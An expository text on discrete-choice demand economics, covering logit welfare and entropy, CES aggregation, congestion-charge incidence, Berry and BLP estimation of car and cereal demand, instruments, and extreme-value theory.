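The car costs $10 a day, the bus is free, and the car's quality is higher by 1. If half the commuters have $50 a day and half have $150, then 47 per cent of the first group and 66 per cent of the second drive, or 56 per cent overall. If everyone has $100 instead, 62 per cent drive. Total income and prices are the same in both cases, so no single consumer could reproduce both results.

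In *Discrete-Choice Models and Representative Consumer Theory*, Dubé, Joo and Kim (2022) prove that, for products people buy one at a time, a representative consumer exists when utility is linear in income. They think one is unlikely to exist otherwise. Even with linear utility, incomes must be high enough to cover the prices, or the model has people spending a negative amount on everything else.

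### Average utility plus entropy

Under the logit, the representative consumer has a simple objective. She chooses shares p_1, …, p_J that add up to one, and maximises

Σ p_j V_j − Σ p_j ln p_j.

The first term is average systematic utility. The second is Shannon entropy, which measures how evenly the shares are spread. It is zero if everyone picks the same option and ln J if all J shares are equal.

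To see that the logit shares are the solution, write L for the log-sum. The logit formula implies V_j = L + ln P_j. Substituting this into the objective turns it into

L − Σ p_j ln(p_j/P_j).

The remaining sum is never negative, and it is zero only when every p_j equals P_j. The maximum is therefore L, and the representative consumer reaches it by choosing the logit probabilities.

In the example, sending everybody by car would score 2, and splitting commuters equally among the three modes would score 1 + ln 3, or 2.10. The logit shares score 2.41, of which 1.58 is average systematic utility and 0.83 is entropy. In *A Representative Consumer Theory of the Logit Model*, Anderson, de Palma and Thisse (1988) interpret the entropy term as this consumer's taste for variety.

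In *Beyond the logit model* (Galichon, 2026), the entropy term equals the average shock of the options people choose, once the shocks are centred on zero. Spreading people across the modes raises total welfare, even if no individual commuter likes variety, because each person can take the mode that suits her for reasons the analyst does not see.

Every other distribution of shocks has its own version of entropy, and the Gumbel distribution is special only in that its version has Shannon's form. With two options, we can find the entropy term for a 60 per cent car share by ranking commuters by how much their shocks favour the car and putting the top 60 per cent in cars. The term is the sum of those drivers' shock differences divided by the total number of commuters.

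The same mathematics describes a person who deliberately randomises. In a perturbed utility model, an agent chooses probabilities directly and incurs a penalty for concentrating them on a few options. *Fenchel-Young Estimators of Perturbed Utility Models* (2026) points out that the choice probabilities are still the derivatives of the agent's maximum utility, even if they don't come from a random-utility model.

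### The link to constant-elasticity demand

Models of trade and economic growth usually assume a consumer who buys a little of every brand. Her utility has a constant elasticity of substitution (CES), so a 1 per cent rise in the relative price of a brand always lowers its relative quantity by the same percentage. Anderson, de Palma and Thisse showed in 1987 that a population of logit households, each buying only one brand, can have the same total demand as this consumer.

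Suppose each household spends a fixed budget b on whichever brand gives it the most value for money. The budget buys b/p_j units of brand j, so price enters utility through its logarithm, V_j = q_j − ln p_j. If the Gumbel shocks have scale μ, the share of households that choose brand j is proportional to

exp(q_j/μ) · p_j^(−1/μ).

Each of them buys b/p_j units, so the quantity sold is proportional to p_j raised to the power −(1 + 1/μ). This is CES demand with an elasticity of 1 + 1/μ. If μ is 0.25, the elasticity is 5, and a brand that costs 10 per cent more than an equally good rival sells 38 per cent fewer units. A price difference affects sales less when households differ more in their unobserved tastes. Anderson, De Palma and Thisse (1988) also described CES demand as a nested logit in which the second stage is a deterministic spending decision.

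The household version is closer to how people shop. Dubé and his co-authors cite evidence that Americans buying packaged goods choose a single brand within a category in more than 90 per cent of transactions. They also extend the equivalence beyond the logit. If households divide their spending in this way, a representative consumer exists for any continuous distribution of shocks, including those behind the mixed logit and the probit, even if household incomes differ. Utility is again linear in income, because a household with twice the budget buys twice as many units of the same brand.

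That is unrealistic for goods such as food, which take up a smaller share of spending as people get richer. *Aggregation and Closed-Form Results for Nonhomothetic CES Preferences* (2023) derives this spending pattern from households' logit choices, but it matches the households to a single consumer by assuming that they all have the same total expenditure.

CES demand has the same weakness as the logit, since the ratio of spending on two brands does not depend on any third brand. But if every price rises by a dollar, CES sales fall because a fixed budget buys less. In a logit with no outside option, every household must still buy one unit, so sales do not change. *Semiparametric Estimation of a CES Demand System* (2015) counts this income effect, which CES produces without an outside option, as an advantage.

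### Who bears the loss

The loss in the car example averages $0.61 but varies across commuters. The 55 per cent who keep driving lose the full dollar. The 12 per cent who switch lose less, 51 cents on average, because they would rather change mode than pay the dollar. The other third, who never drove, lose nothing.

Delle Site and colleagues made the same kind of calculation for a congestion charge. They fitted a logit to 221,571 travel observations from the French department that contains Lyon, and applied it to an idealised road into a city centre. Each additional driver slows traffic, but drivers ignore this effect when they choose how to travel. The researchers found the best share for each mode of travel by maximising average utility plus entropy, allowing driving time to increase with the car's share. They then calculated the charge that would produce those shares.

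The charge of about €3.46 cut the share of drivers from 63.3 to 51.3 per cent and shortened the drive from 29 minutes to 23. The average commuter lost €1.50 a trip.

| Group | Share of commuters | Average loss per trip |
|---|---|---|
| Keep driving | 51.3% | €2.62 |
| Stop driving | 12.0% | €1.32 |
| Never drove | 36.7% | €0 |

These losses don't include the revenue from the charge, which is €1.77 per commuter. If the city returned the revenue equally to all commuters, they would gain 27 cents on average. People who never drove would gain €1.77 and those who stopped driving about 45 cents, but those who kept driving would still lose 84 cents. The average doesn't show the loss to this last group, which is the most likely to oppose the charge.

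The amounts in euros also depend on an assumed value of time. The model contained travel times but no prices, so the researchers valued an hour at €9.17, based on earlier studies. If an hour were worth 50% more, every loss in the table would be 50% larger.

Adding up losses in euros gives a euro lost by a poor commuter the same weight as a euro lost by a rich one. The log-sum provides no basis for judging whether that is fair. An analyst who thinks it is unfair can calculate losses separately by income group and weight them differently.

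### When a dollar is not always worth the same

If utility is not linear in income, the log-sum still measures the change in expected utility, but no single number converts it into dollars. For the commuter with $50 a day and logarithmic utility, a parking charge that raises the cost of driving from $10 to $30 lowers expected utility by 0.61. An extra dollar is worth 0.1 units of utility to her if she takes the bus and 0.125 if she drives at the old price, so the calculated loss is $6.10 or $4.88, depending on which value the analyst uses. The average payment that would restore her utility is $5.56.

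That payment has no simple formula, but an analyst can compute it by drawing random shocks or evaluating a one-dimensional integral. The exact calculation matters mainly for large changes. If the cost of driving rises by only $1, dividing by 0.125 gives an answer within a cent of the exact one. Transport studies have traditionally ignored income effects because fares take up a small part of most budgets, but this becomes harder to defend as road charges rise.

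McFadden argues that the exact payment is not always the right measure, because it assumes that people receive the money before they choose and may choose differently as a result. When a court compensates customers for a past harm, they have already chosen. For such cases he proposes dividing the loss of utility by the utility of an extra dollar in the original situation. All these measures agree when the utility of an extra dollar is constant.

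### When the shocks are mistakes

The log-sum includes the chosen option's shock in a person's welfare, which is right if the shocks are tastes but not if they are mistakes. Manski and Sheshinski (2023) study the case of mistakes in *The Subtlety of Optimal Paternalism in a Population with Bounded Rationality*. People try to maximise utility but measure it with random error, so their true welfare is the systematic utility of whatever they pick.

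The choice probabilities are the same in both cases, but the welfare effects differ. With a dollar again worth 0.5 units, the average effects in the car, tram and bus example are as follows.

| Change | Shocks are tastes | Shocks are mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| Driving costs $1 more | −$0.61 | −$0.85 |
| The bus line closes | −$0.19 | +$0.31 |

If the shocks are mistakes, the price rise does more harm, because it pushes some people into modes that are worse for them by much more than a dollar. Closing the bus line then helps, because everyone who took the bus would have been better off in a car or on the tram. The case for removing an option can therefore depend entirely on whether the shocks are mistakes, which we cannot confirm from choice data.

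This gives a planner little reason to remove options. Manski and Sheshinski show that if the errors follow a Gumbel distribution, their scale measures how rational the population is, and people who make smaller errors do better from any list of two or more options. But the best list does not always get longer as people become more rational. To find it, the planner must know both how tastes vary and how large the errors are, and Manski and Sheshinski doubt that she usually does.

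Suppose treatment A would work for 60 per cent of patients and treatment B for 50 per cent, and nothing is known about how the two groups overlap or how well patients choose. An earlier result by Manski shows that if patients choose for themselves, the share who end up with a treatment that works could be anything from 10 to 100 per cent.

A richer model of tastes can narrow the dispute. If repeated choices show that someone consistently prefers quiet lakes, a mixed logit moves that preference from the shock into her own systematic utility, which counts as welfare under both interpretations. The dispute then concerns only the remaining shock.

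McFadden (2017) separates the utility that guides a decision from the utility a person experiences afterwards. The distinction is useful when the analyst knows what people got wrong. Suppose drivers pay a hidden $1 fee that they don't notice when choosing. Nobody switches to avoid it, so it costs the average commuter 67 cents, instead of the 61 cents it would cost if drivers noticed it. The 67-cent figure is the same whether the shocks are tastes or mistakes, because the fee doesn't change anyone's choice.

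## Estimating demand from market shares when firms set prices

The earlier calculations derived market shares from known coefficients. An analyst who studies cars or breakfast cereals usually has to estimate the coefficients from the shares. For each market, such as a city or country in a given year, she knows every product's sales, price and attributes, but not who bought what. Surveys of buyers are often too small. In the early 1990s, the US Consumer Expenditure Survey recorded about 500 new-car purchases a year, when more than 100 models were on sale.

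Market data also pose a problem that the BART study did not have, because sellers choose prices and know things about their products that the analyst does not.

### Quality that the analyst does not see

Write the systematic utility of product j as

V_j = x_j'β − αp_j + ξ_j,

where p_j is its price, α the value of a dollar and x_j its other recorded attributes. The new term, ξ_j, is unobserved quality. For a car it covers style, prestige, reputation and whatever else buyers and makers can see but the data leave out. Unlike the shock ε, it is the same for every buyer, so it does not average out in a large market.

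Without ξ, the model could not fit national sales data. If 100 million households each independently buy a certain car with probability 0.001, sales will be within about 600 of 100,000 in 95 per cent of years. Any larger gap between predicted and actual sales would refute the model, and a formula based on a few attributes never comes that close. Berry, Levinsohn and Pakes (1995), in *Automobile Prices in Market Equilibrium*, describe this as an embarrassing problem in earlier work on market data.

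Unobserved quality also distorts the estimated effect of price. Suppose two cars have the same recorded attributes, but one costs $10,000 and the other $12,000. With α at 0.2 per thousand dollars, the higher price lowers the second car's V by 0.4. If its better styling adds 0.5, its V is 0.1 higher than the cheaper car's, and it outsells that car by about 10 per cent. An analyst who leaves out styling would conclude that an extra $1,000 raises utility by 0.05.

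Price and styling are correlated because the maker knew the styling would sell and charged more for it. In real data, the bias is seldom large enough to reverse the sign of the price coefficient, but it still makes buyers look less sensitive to price than they are, and a larger sample does not remove it.

### Berry's inversion

Instrumental variables, the usual remedy for this kind of bias, are simplest to use when the unobserved term enters an equation additively. In the logit formula, however, ξ is inside an exponential, and each product's share also depends on the ξ of every other product. Berry (1994), in *Estimating Discrete-Choice Models of Product Differentiation*, proposed solving the share equations for V before applying instruments.

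Let s_j be the share of households that buy product j and s_0 the share that choose the outside option, which here means buying none of the listed products. Set the systematic utility of the outside option to zero. Then

s_j = exp(V_j) / (1 + Σ exp(V_k)) and s_0 = 1 / (1 + Σ exp(V_k)).

Dividing the first equation by the second removes the denominator, and taking logarithms gives

ln s_j − ln s_0 = V_j = x_j'β − αp_j + ξ_j.

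Suppose 20 per cent of households in a town buy car A, 10 per cent buy car B and 70 per cent buy neither. The systematic utilities are ln(0.2/0.7) = −1.25 for A and ln(0.1/0.7) = −1.95 for B. Both are negative because most households prefer to buy neither car. The analyst now has a linear regression with ln s_j − ln s_0 as the dependent variable and ξ_j as the error term.

For a nested logit with A and B in one nest with similarity σ, the analyst also subtracts σ times the logarithm of each car's share within the nest. With σ at 0.5, V is −1.05 for A and −1.40 for B. The within-nest share also depends on ξ, so estimating σ requires another instrument.

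### Instruments

An instrument is a variable that moves the price but is unrelated to unobserved quality. Suppose freight costs $500 more per car to inland towns than to ports, and prices average $400 higher inland. If ln s_j − ln s_0 averages 0.08 lower inland, α is 0.08/0.4, or 0.2 per thousand dollars. This holds as long as people inland do not like the cars more or less for reasons other than price.

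When there are several coefficients, the analyst chooses their values so that the implied values of ξ are uncorrelated with every instrument. Attributes such as engine power can serve as their own instruments if they are unrelated to ξ, but price cannot.

Good data on costs are rare, so Berry and colleagues relied mainly on the attributes of other cars. A car with many close rivals has a low markup, so its price is low for reasons unrelated to its own styling. For each attribute, such as size, they used three instruments: the car's own size, the total size of the same firm's other cars, and the total size of rival firms' cars. The constant also counts as an attribute, equal to one for every car, so its totals add the number of other models the firm sells and the number its rivals sell.

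These instruments are valid only if recorded attributes are unrelated to unobserved quality. Berry and colleagues call this a strong assumption and a natural starting place. The assumption is doubtful for cars, because a firm that pays for a more powerful engine may well pay for better styling too.

### Price elasticities under the logit

The derivatives of the logit formula show how sales respond to prices:

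∂s_j/∂p_j = −αs_j(1 − s_j) and ∂s_j/∂p_k = αs_j s_k.

An elasticity is the percentage change in sales when a price rises by 1 per cent. Multiplying each derivative by the price and dividing by the share gives −αp_j(1 − s_j) for a product's own price and αp_k s_k for a rival's price.

If A and B both cost $10,000 and α is 0.2 per thousand dollars, a 1 per cent rise in A's price lowers A's sales by 1.6 per cent. It raises both B's sales and the number of households that buy neither car by 0.4 per cent. The cross-price elasticity does not depend on B's price, share or other characteristics. As IIA requires, buyers who leave A spread over the other options in proportion to those options' market shares, so one in eight chooses B and seven in eight buy no car.

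In an example from Berry and colleagues, a cheap Yugo and an expensive Mercedes have the same market share. Under the logit model, a rise in the price of a BMW must then send as many buyers to the Yugo as to the Mercedes.

The logit formula also fixes how much firms charge above cost. A firm with one product and a constant marginal cost c earns (p_j − c)s_j per household. Setting the derivative with respect to price to zero gives a markup of

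p_j − c = 1 / (α(1 − s_j)).

When shares are small, every product has a markup of about 1/α, whether it is a Yugo or a Mercedes. A firm with several products takes into account that some of the buyers it loses on one will switch to another of its products, so its total share replaces s_j in the formula.

### What the plain logit implied for American cars

Berry and colleagues collected list prices, sales and attributes for almost every car sold in the United States from 1971 to 1990. The data covered 997 distinct models and had 2,217 observations, one for each year a model was on sale. The attributes were size, the ratio of horsepower to weight, the distance a car could travel on a dollar of petrol, and whether air conditioning was standard. Berry and colleagues treated every American household as a potential buyer each year, so the outside option had a share of about 90 per cent.

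An ordinary regression gave a price coefficient of −0.089 per thousand dollars. By the elasticity formula, demand for any car cheaper than about $11,200 then has an elasticity below 1 in absolute value. This was true of 1,494 of the 2,217 observations, which cannot be right if firms maximise profit, because a firm could then raise its price, take in more money and build fewer cars.

With instruments, the price coefficient grew in magnitude to −0.216, and only 22 inelastic cases remained. The coefficients on power and air conditioning, which had been slightly negative, became clearly positive. The paper prints a standard error of 0.123 for the new price coefficient, but this must be a misprint for a number about ten times smaller. The paper also reports that the number of inelastic cases stays between 7 and 101 when the coefficient moves by two standard errors, which would be impossible with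 a standard error as large as 0.123.

Instruments correct the average response to price but do not change the pattern of substitution. The estimated markups ranged only from $4,630 for the BMW to $4,805 for the Chevrolet Cavalier (all prices here are in 1983 dollars), close to 1/0.216 in thousands of dollars. The Cavalier's markup was higher only because General Motors sold more cars in total than BMW. The car's price in 1990 was $5,797, so by this estimate it cost less than $1,000 to build.

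### Adding differences in taste

Berry and colleagues solved the substitution problem with a mixed logit. The utility of car j for household i is

U_ij = α ln(y_i − p_j) + Σ (β_k + τ_k ν_ik) x_jk + ξ_j + ε_ij,

where the sum runs over the attributes. Income y_i comes from a distribution fitted to a government survey, so a dollar matters more to poorer households. Each ν_ik is a draw from a standard normal distribution, β_k is the average taste for attribute k, and τ_k is the spread of that taste. A household that gives up one large car now probably buys another, because it chose the first one partly for its size.

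The simulation method for individual choices does not apply directly because the data contain only totals, and the shares have no simple inverse. The part of utility that is the same for every household is δ_j = x_j'β + ξ_j. Estimation works as follows.

1. Draw a sample of simulated households, each with an income and a set of tastes ν, and store it.
2. Guess α and the spreads τ.
3. Guess δ for every car. Calculate each simulated household's logit probabilities and average them to get predicted shares.
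4. Add ln(observed share) − ln(predicted share) to each δ. Repeat from step 3 until the two sets of shares match.
5. Regress δ on the attributes, using the instruments, to get β. The residuals are the estimates of ξ.
6. Calculate the markups that maximise each firm's profit given its rivals' prices, and subtract them from prices to get marginal costs. Regress the logarithm of cost on the attributes and keep these residuals too.
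7. Multiply both sets of residuals by their instruments and average the results. These averages, called moments, should be close to zero at the true parameters. Combine them into one number that measures their distance from zero.
8. Change α and τ and return to step 3, until that number stops falling.

Step 4 raises δ for cars whose share the model underpredicts and lowers it for the others. Berry and colleagues proved that it is a contraction, which brings any two starting guesses closer together and so leads to a single solution. (The proof puts an upper limit on δ, which they never had to impose in practice.)

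The town with two cars illustrates the procedure, even though the plain logit doesn't need it. Starting from δ = 0 for both cars, the predicted shares are one third each. The first correction adds ln(0.2) − ln(0.333) to A's δ, taking it to −0.51. Repeating the step gives −0.97, then −1.16, and the values approach the correct −1.25. Each round after the first leaves 30 per cent of the remaining gap in exp(δ), a fraction equal to the two cars' combined share.

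Researchers can estimate the spread of tastes from market totals because the cars on sale change from year to year. If a new small car takes its buyers mainly from other small cars, tastes for size must differ a lot. Berry and colleagues found it much harder to separate the average taste from the spread of tastes with one year of data than with twenty.

### Elasticities and markups in the full model

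The table compares four 1990 cars. The plain logit elasticities follow from that model's price coefficient of −0.216, and the other figures are estimates reported by Berry and colleagues. The last column shows what share of the buyers who leave a model when its price rises slightly would buy no new car.

| Car | Price | Elasticity, plain logit | Elasticity, full model | Markup, full model | Leave for no new car, full model |
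|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mazda 323 | $5,049 | −1.1 | −6.4 | $801 | 27% |
| Honda Accord | $9,292 | −2.0 | −4.8 | $1,992 | 22% |
| Lincoln Town Car | $21,412 | −4.6 | −4.3 | $5,596 | 20% |
| BMW 735i | $37,490 | −8.1 | −3.5 | $10,975 | 10% |

In the plain logit, elasticity rises in proportion to price, so luxury cars have the most price-sensitive buyers. The full model reverses this, because people who buy expensive cars are richer and have fewer close substitutes to choose from. Its markups range from 16 per cent of the price for the Mazda to 29 per cent for the BMW. The average markup is nearly the same in both models, so it would not have revealed the plain logit's error.

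In the plain logit, about 91 per cent of the buyers who give up a car switch to the outside option, regardless of which car it is. In the full model the share is 10 to 27 per cent, depending on the car, and Berry and colleagues thought even that was a bit large.

Substitution between cars is also more believable. If the Lexus LS400 costs $1,000 more, sales of the BMW 735i rise by 0.34 per cent, those of the Cadillac Seville by 0.26 per cent and those of the Mazda 323 by 0.002 per cent. Under the plain logit, all three would rise by about 0.01 per cent.

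As with the anglers and their campgrounds, some buyers can care strongly about a feature even when the average taste for it is weak. The average taste for fuel economy was indistinguishable from zero, but the spread of tastes across buyers was large and precisely estimated. A 10 per cent improvement in fuel economy would raise sales of the Mazda by about 10 per cent and leave those of the BMW almost unchanged.

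The individual markups are less certain than the pattern. Berry and colleagues tried six other lists of attributes and cost variables, and the Mazda's markup ranged from $828 to $1,616 and the BMW's from $7,605 to $13,646. The Lexus's markup was $9,030 in the main model but $4,791 when horsepower and weight entered separately instead of as a ratio.

In a companion paper, they also tested the model by using it to predict the fuel economy of new cars after petrol prices jumped in 1973. The predictions for 1974 and 1975 were almost exact. From 1976 they got steadily worse, because manufacturers had begun to introduce small, efficient cars and the model held the list of cars fixed. The accuracy of the early predictions is good evidence for the estimated tastes, but the later errors show how soon a forecast can fail when firms redesign their products.

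### Breakfast cereal and collusion

Estimated markups can help distinguish collusion from ordinary pricing, because the same demand implies different markups under different assumptions about who sets prices. In the earlier example of cars A and B, with α at 0.2 per thousand dollars, the observed shares imply markups of $6,250 for A and $5,560 for B if separate firms sell them. If one firm owns both, or the two firms collude perfectly, the markup on each is $7,140. Independent evidence on costs can show which assumption is more accurate.

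Aviv Nevo applied this idea in 2001 to the American cereal industry, where a few companies sold most brands at prices far above cost. Nevo used sales by city and quarter, and gave each brand its own constant to capture the unobserved quality that stays the same across cities and quarters. The remaining ξ reflects local and temporary changes in a brand's appeal. As an instrument for a brand's price in one city, Nevo used its price in other cities, which reflects the same production costs but not the same local tastes. A national advertising campaign would undermine this instrument, since it could raise demand and prices everywhere at once.

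Nevo calculated what margins would be if a separate firm priced each brand, if each company priced its own brands together, and if all the companies colluded fully. Margins in accounting data fitted the second case and were well below those in the third. Nevo concluded that margins were high because the companies owned portfolios of differentiated brands and influenced how buyers perceived quality, and that collusion was not needed to explain them. This conclusion depends on the accounting data, because costs and the form of competition cannot both be estimated from prices and sales without further instruments.

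### Weak instruments

An instrument that barely moves prices gives imprecise and often biased estimates. Timothy Armstrong showed in 2016 that the attributes of rival products can become weak instruments when a market has many products, because markups then hardly vary. In that case the analyst needs variables that shift costs.

Conlon and Gortmaker (2020), in *Best Practices for Differentiated Products Demand Estimation with PyBLP*, tested several remedies on simulated markets. One is to replace the totals of rivals' attributes with measures of closeness, such as the number of rival products of similar size, which did better than the totals. Another is to approximate the optimal instruments, which are the expected changes in the residuals when each parameter changes. Berry and colleagues thought in 1995 that these were very difficult, if not impossible, to compute, but faster methods take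 seconds for a problem the size of theirs.

Combining approximately optimal instruments with the pricing equations of step 6 gave the best estimates, which were good even when the correlation between price and the cost variable was only about 0.2.

This remedy requires the analyst to know how firms compete. If she assumes ordinary competition but the firms collude, the pricing equations will distort the demand estimates. Many studies omit the equations for that reason. Conlon and Gortmaker suggest estimating the model with and without them and testing whether the two versions conflict. In their simulations, the test usually rejected a wrong assumption about competition and did not reject a correct one.

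More detailed data can also improve estimates, particularly of how much tastes vary. Berry, Levinsohn and Pakes (2004), in *Differentiated Products Demand Systems from a Combination of Micro and Macro Data*, used a survey that asked car buyers for their second choice. If most buyers of one large car name another large car, the analyst observes substitution directly rather than inferring it from changes in prices or in the cars on sale. *Incorporating Micro Data into Differentiated Products Demand Estimation with PyBLP* reports that well-chosen summary statistics from such surveys can substantially improve estimates from small samples.

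### Numerical problems

The function that step 8 minimises can have several local minima, unlike the log-likelihood of a conditional logit, which has a single peak. Christopher Knittel and Konstantinos Metaxoglou reported in 2014 that searches using different starting values or programs often stopped at different parameters, with widely different elasticities and welfare effects. Published results might therefore depend on which program a researcher used.

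Conlon and Gortmaker could not reproduce most of these difficulties once they set up the computation carefully. They supplied exact derivatives to the search program, ruled out absurd parameter values and tried several starting points. They also ran the share-matching loop until the logarithms of predicted and observed shares differed by at most about one part in a trillion, because errors in that loop carry over into the estimates. Different search programs then reached nearly the same answers. Multiple low points seem to be rare when the instruments are good, so an analyst who keeps finding them has more reason to suspect the data or the instruments than the software.

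Matching the shares takes longer when few people choose the outside option, for the reason shown in the two-car example. When Conlon and Gortmaker lowered the outside share from 91 to 27 per cent, the number of repetitions rose about fivefold. It only about doubled for an accelerated version, which uses the last few steps to predict where the sequence will converge.

### Products that nobody buys

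Berry's inversion requires every product to have a positive share, because it takes the logarithm of each share and the logarithm of zero is undefined. The national car sales data that Berry and colleagues used met this requirement. The rarest car, a 1973 Toyota, sold 49 units, and they had left out exotic makes such as Ferrari. But if each household in a town of 5,000 households buys a certain luxury car with probability 1 in 10,000, there is a 61 per cent chance that nobody in the town buys one. Weekly sales data from a single shop also contain many zeros.

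Dropping the unsold products biases the estimates. An expensive car will appear in the remaining data mainly where its unobserved quality is high, so a high price seems to reduce demand less than it really does. Replacing zero with a small number is no better, because the estimates depend on the number chosen. Using half a sale instead of a hundredth of a sale raises ln s_j by 3.9. If α is 0.2 per thousand dollars, that has the same effect on V as a price cut of nearly $20,000.

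The analyst can avoid most zero shares by combining weeks or towns, but this loses the price variation between them. She can also treat sales as random counts and use maximum likelihood, which allows zeros. But if each product in each market has its own unrestricted unobserved quality ξ, the best-fitting ξ for an unsold product is minus infinity, like the constant for a mode of transport that nobody chose. She therefore has to assume a distribution for ξ, which Berry's method does not require.

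### What the outside option contains

Sales figures do not show how many people considered buying and decided not to, so the analyst has to choose the size of the market, and some results depend on her choice. If she counts twice as many potential buyers in the town with two cars, the shares become 0.1 and 0.05 for the cars and 0.85 for buying neither. Both values of V fall by 0.89, so the difference between them stays the same. But A's price elasticity rises in size from 1.6 to 1.8, and the proportion of buyers leaving A who buy no car rises from 87.5 to 94 per cent.

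The outside option is also a mixture of alternatives. A household that does not buy a new car might buy a used one, keep its old one or get a bus pass. In Nevo's cereal study, the outside option was every other breakfast, including omelettes and pancakes. *Random Utility with Aggregation* (Liao, Saito and Sandroni, 2026) studies what happens when this mixture varies between consumers or markets and the analyst cannot observe it.

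Suppose the weights in the logit formula are 1 for cereal A, 0.8 for cereal B, 1 for pancakes and 3 for omelettes. In half of all towns, shops stock A but not B, and A gets 1/5, or 20 per cent, of breakfasts. In the other half, shops stock both cereals, but eggs are scarce, so pancakes are the only other option. A then gets 1/2.8, or 36 per cent. An analyst who lumps omelettes and pancakes together would see A's share rise when B is available, which violates regularity even though everyone has stable preferences.

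The inversion gives wrong answers here too. It assigns A a V of −1.39 in the first group of towns and 0 in the second, for an average of −0.69, and it assigns B −0.22. B therefore appears to be the better cereal, but A outsells it wherever stores stock both. Liao and colleagues found such reversals in their simulations.

They prove that the mixture can safely be treated as one option if either of two conditions holds. The first is that nobody ranks a listed product between two of the mixture's components, as someone would who prefers omelettes to cereal A and cereal A to pancakes. The second is that the mixture does not depend on which listed products are on sale. The example violates both conditions.

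If neither condition holds, random utility still restricts behaviour in two ways. When only the listed products are available, choices must follow a random-utility model, and adding the outside option must not raise any listed product's share. But in market data the outside option is always available, so an analyst cannot check either restriction.

In the plain logit, a constant for each market, shared by all its listed products, partly solves this problem. Differences in the outside option change every V in the market by the same amount, so the constant absorbs them. In the example, the analyst would then correctly rank A above B. But the analyst still wouldn't know what the outside option contains, and so couldn't predict how many people would stop eating cereal if eggs became plentiful.

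### Demand without the logit formula

All these methods assume Gumbel shocks, and usually normal tastes as well. In *Identification of Discrete Choice Demand From Market Level Data*, Berry and Haile (2009) proved, without assuming any particular distribution, that market data can determine demand, given suitable instruments and a restriction on how unobserved quality enters utility.

The restriction is that ξ_j combines with at least one recorded attribute x_j in a single index, x_j + ξ_j, after a choice of units. If the products are substitutes for one another, each set of shares and prices is compatible with only one set of indices. The share equations can therefore be inverted, as in the logit:

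x_j + ξ_j = h_j(all shares, all prices).

For the plain logit, h_j is ln s_j − ln s_0 + αp_j, apart from scale and the other attributes. In general h_j is unknown, but ξ_j still enters additively, so the analyst can use instruments to determine h_j as she would the coefficients of a regression. Once she knows every h_j, she also knows how each share responds to each price.

This is consistent with the earlier result that many shock distributions can fit a single set of shares, because Berry and Haile use variation across a large number of markets. Their result also requires instruments that separately move the share and price of every product, since each h_j depends on all of them. With 24 cereals, that means 48 variables. No real dataset has nearly enough variation for this, and in practice researchers rely on the assumed distributions to determine what the data cannot.

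A model's fit to market shares is a poor guide to how accurately it estimates price elasticities. Once each product has its own ξ, even the plain logit fits every share exactly. In *Could It Have Fit Anything?*, Fudenberg, Gao and You (2026) fitted models to simulated demand systems with known price elasticities. The nested and mixed logits matched the shares better than the plain logit but did not give more accurate elasticities. An AI agent that wrote and ran its own code approximated both shares and elasticities more closely than any of the three logits. It also predicted shares better in real cereal data, partly because it could use differences between individual brands that the logit specifications left out. The true elasticities are not directly observable in the cereal data, so those data cannot be used to check whether the agent's estimates were more accurate there too.

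## What happens as the number of products and sellers grows

Around 100 million American households might buy a car, and they choose among more than 100 models. As the number of households grows, market shares get closer to the choice probabilities, whatever the distribution of the shocks. When there are more models, each buyer picks the best of a longer list, so her choice depends on unusually high shocks from the upper tail of the distribution. In the earlier example with three ways to get to work, Gumbel and normal shocks gave shares within two percentage points of each other. With hundreds of sellers, the two distributions give different predictions of how much buyers gain from variety and how far competition lowers prices.

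### The best of many draws

Extreme-value theory describes the largest of many independent draws from one distribution. The statisticians Ronald Fisher and Leonard Tippett found in 1928 that, after a suitable shift and change of units, its distribution can settle into only three shapes. Boris Gnedenko completed the proof in 1943. The shape depends on the upper tail of the original distribution:

- Draws with an upper limit, such as uniform ones, typically lead to a reversed Weibull distribution, which has an upper limit too.
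- Draws whose tail falls like a power, as the Pareto distribution's does, lead to a Fréchet distribution, which has a very long tail.
- Draws from many common distributions with thinner tails, including the normal, the exponential and the lognormal, lead to a Gumbel distribution.

A single draw from a standard exponential distribution exceeds x + ln J with probability exp(−x)/J, so all J independent draws stay below that level with probability (1 − exp(−x)/J)^J. As J grows, this probability approaches exp(−exp(−x)), the standard Gumbel distribution function. The distribution of the largest of J normal draws also approaches a Gumbel in shape, but its spread shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√(2 ln J).

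The theorem gives some support for assuming Gumbel shocks when an option is itself the best of many. For example, a household that moves to a neighbourhood may have picked its favourite among 1,000 homes there. If the homes' shocks are independent and normal, the neighbourhood's shock is close to Gumbel. But homes in one neighbourhood usually share unobserved attributes, so their shocks are not independent. Neighbourhoods with different numbers of homes would also have shocks with different spreads, which the conditional logit does not allow.

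For a single car or bus line, the theorem offers no support. A buyer's shock for one car adds up many small reasons for liking or disliking it, and a sum of many small independent influences tends towards a normal distribution.

Choices need not follow the logit formula even if the utility of the best option has a Gumbel distribution. Suppose products of type A have a systematic utility 0.4 higher than those of type B, and every product has a normal shock with standard deviation 1. With one product of each type, the odds that a buyer chooses type A are 1.6 to 1. With 1,000 of each, they are about 4 to 1. With standard Gumbel shocks, the odds would be 1.5 to 1 in both cases.

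### Gains from variety

If J equally good products each have a systematic utility of zero and Gumbel shocks with scale μ, the log-sum, which measures expected utility up to a constant, is μ ln J. Each tenfold increase in the number of products, whether from 10 to 100 or from 100 to 1,000, adds μ ln 10, or about 2.3μ, so expected utility grows without limit. In the plain logit for American cars, the price coefficient is −0.216 per thousand dollars, which makes μ worth $4,630. Ten times as many equally good models would therefore be worth about $10,700 to each buyer, more than the price of a Honda Accord in the same data.

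The table gives the average shock of the best option for three distributions, all with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.

| Number of options | Uniform | Normal | Gumbel |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.42 | 1.54 | 1.80 |
| 100 | 1.70 | 2.51 | 3.59 |
| 1,000 | 1.73 | 3.24 | 5.39 |

With uniform shocks, the first 100 options provide nearly all the possible gain. With normal shocks, the gain has no limit, but each tenfold increase in the number of options adds less than the one before.

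Bajari and Benkard (2003), in *Discrete Choice Models as Structural Models of Demand*, trace several awkward results to shocks without an upper limit. As products multiply, the share of the outside option goes to zero unless the systematic utility of nearly all products falls without limit. Yet people who do not eat breakfast will not buy cereal however many kinds a shop stocks. In the plain logit for cars, the outside option's share of about 90 per cent would fall to 47 per cent with ten times as many equally attractive models, and to 8 per cent with a hundred times as many.

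An analyst who refits the model after the new products arrive will match the true share of the outside option by lowering every V. Bajari and Benkard object that V is supposed to describe the products and buyers' tastes, which have not changed. The analyst also cannot refit the model when forecasting the effect of products that do not exist yet.

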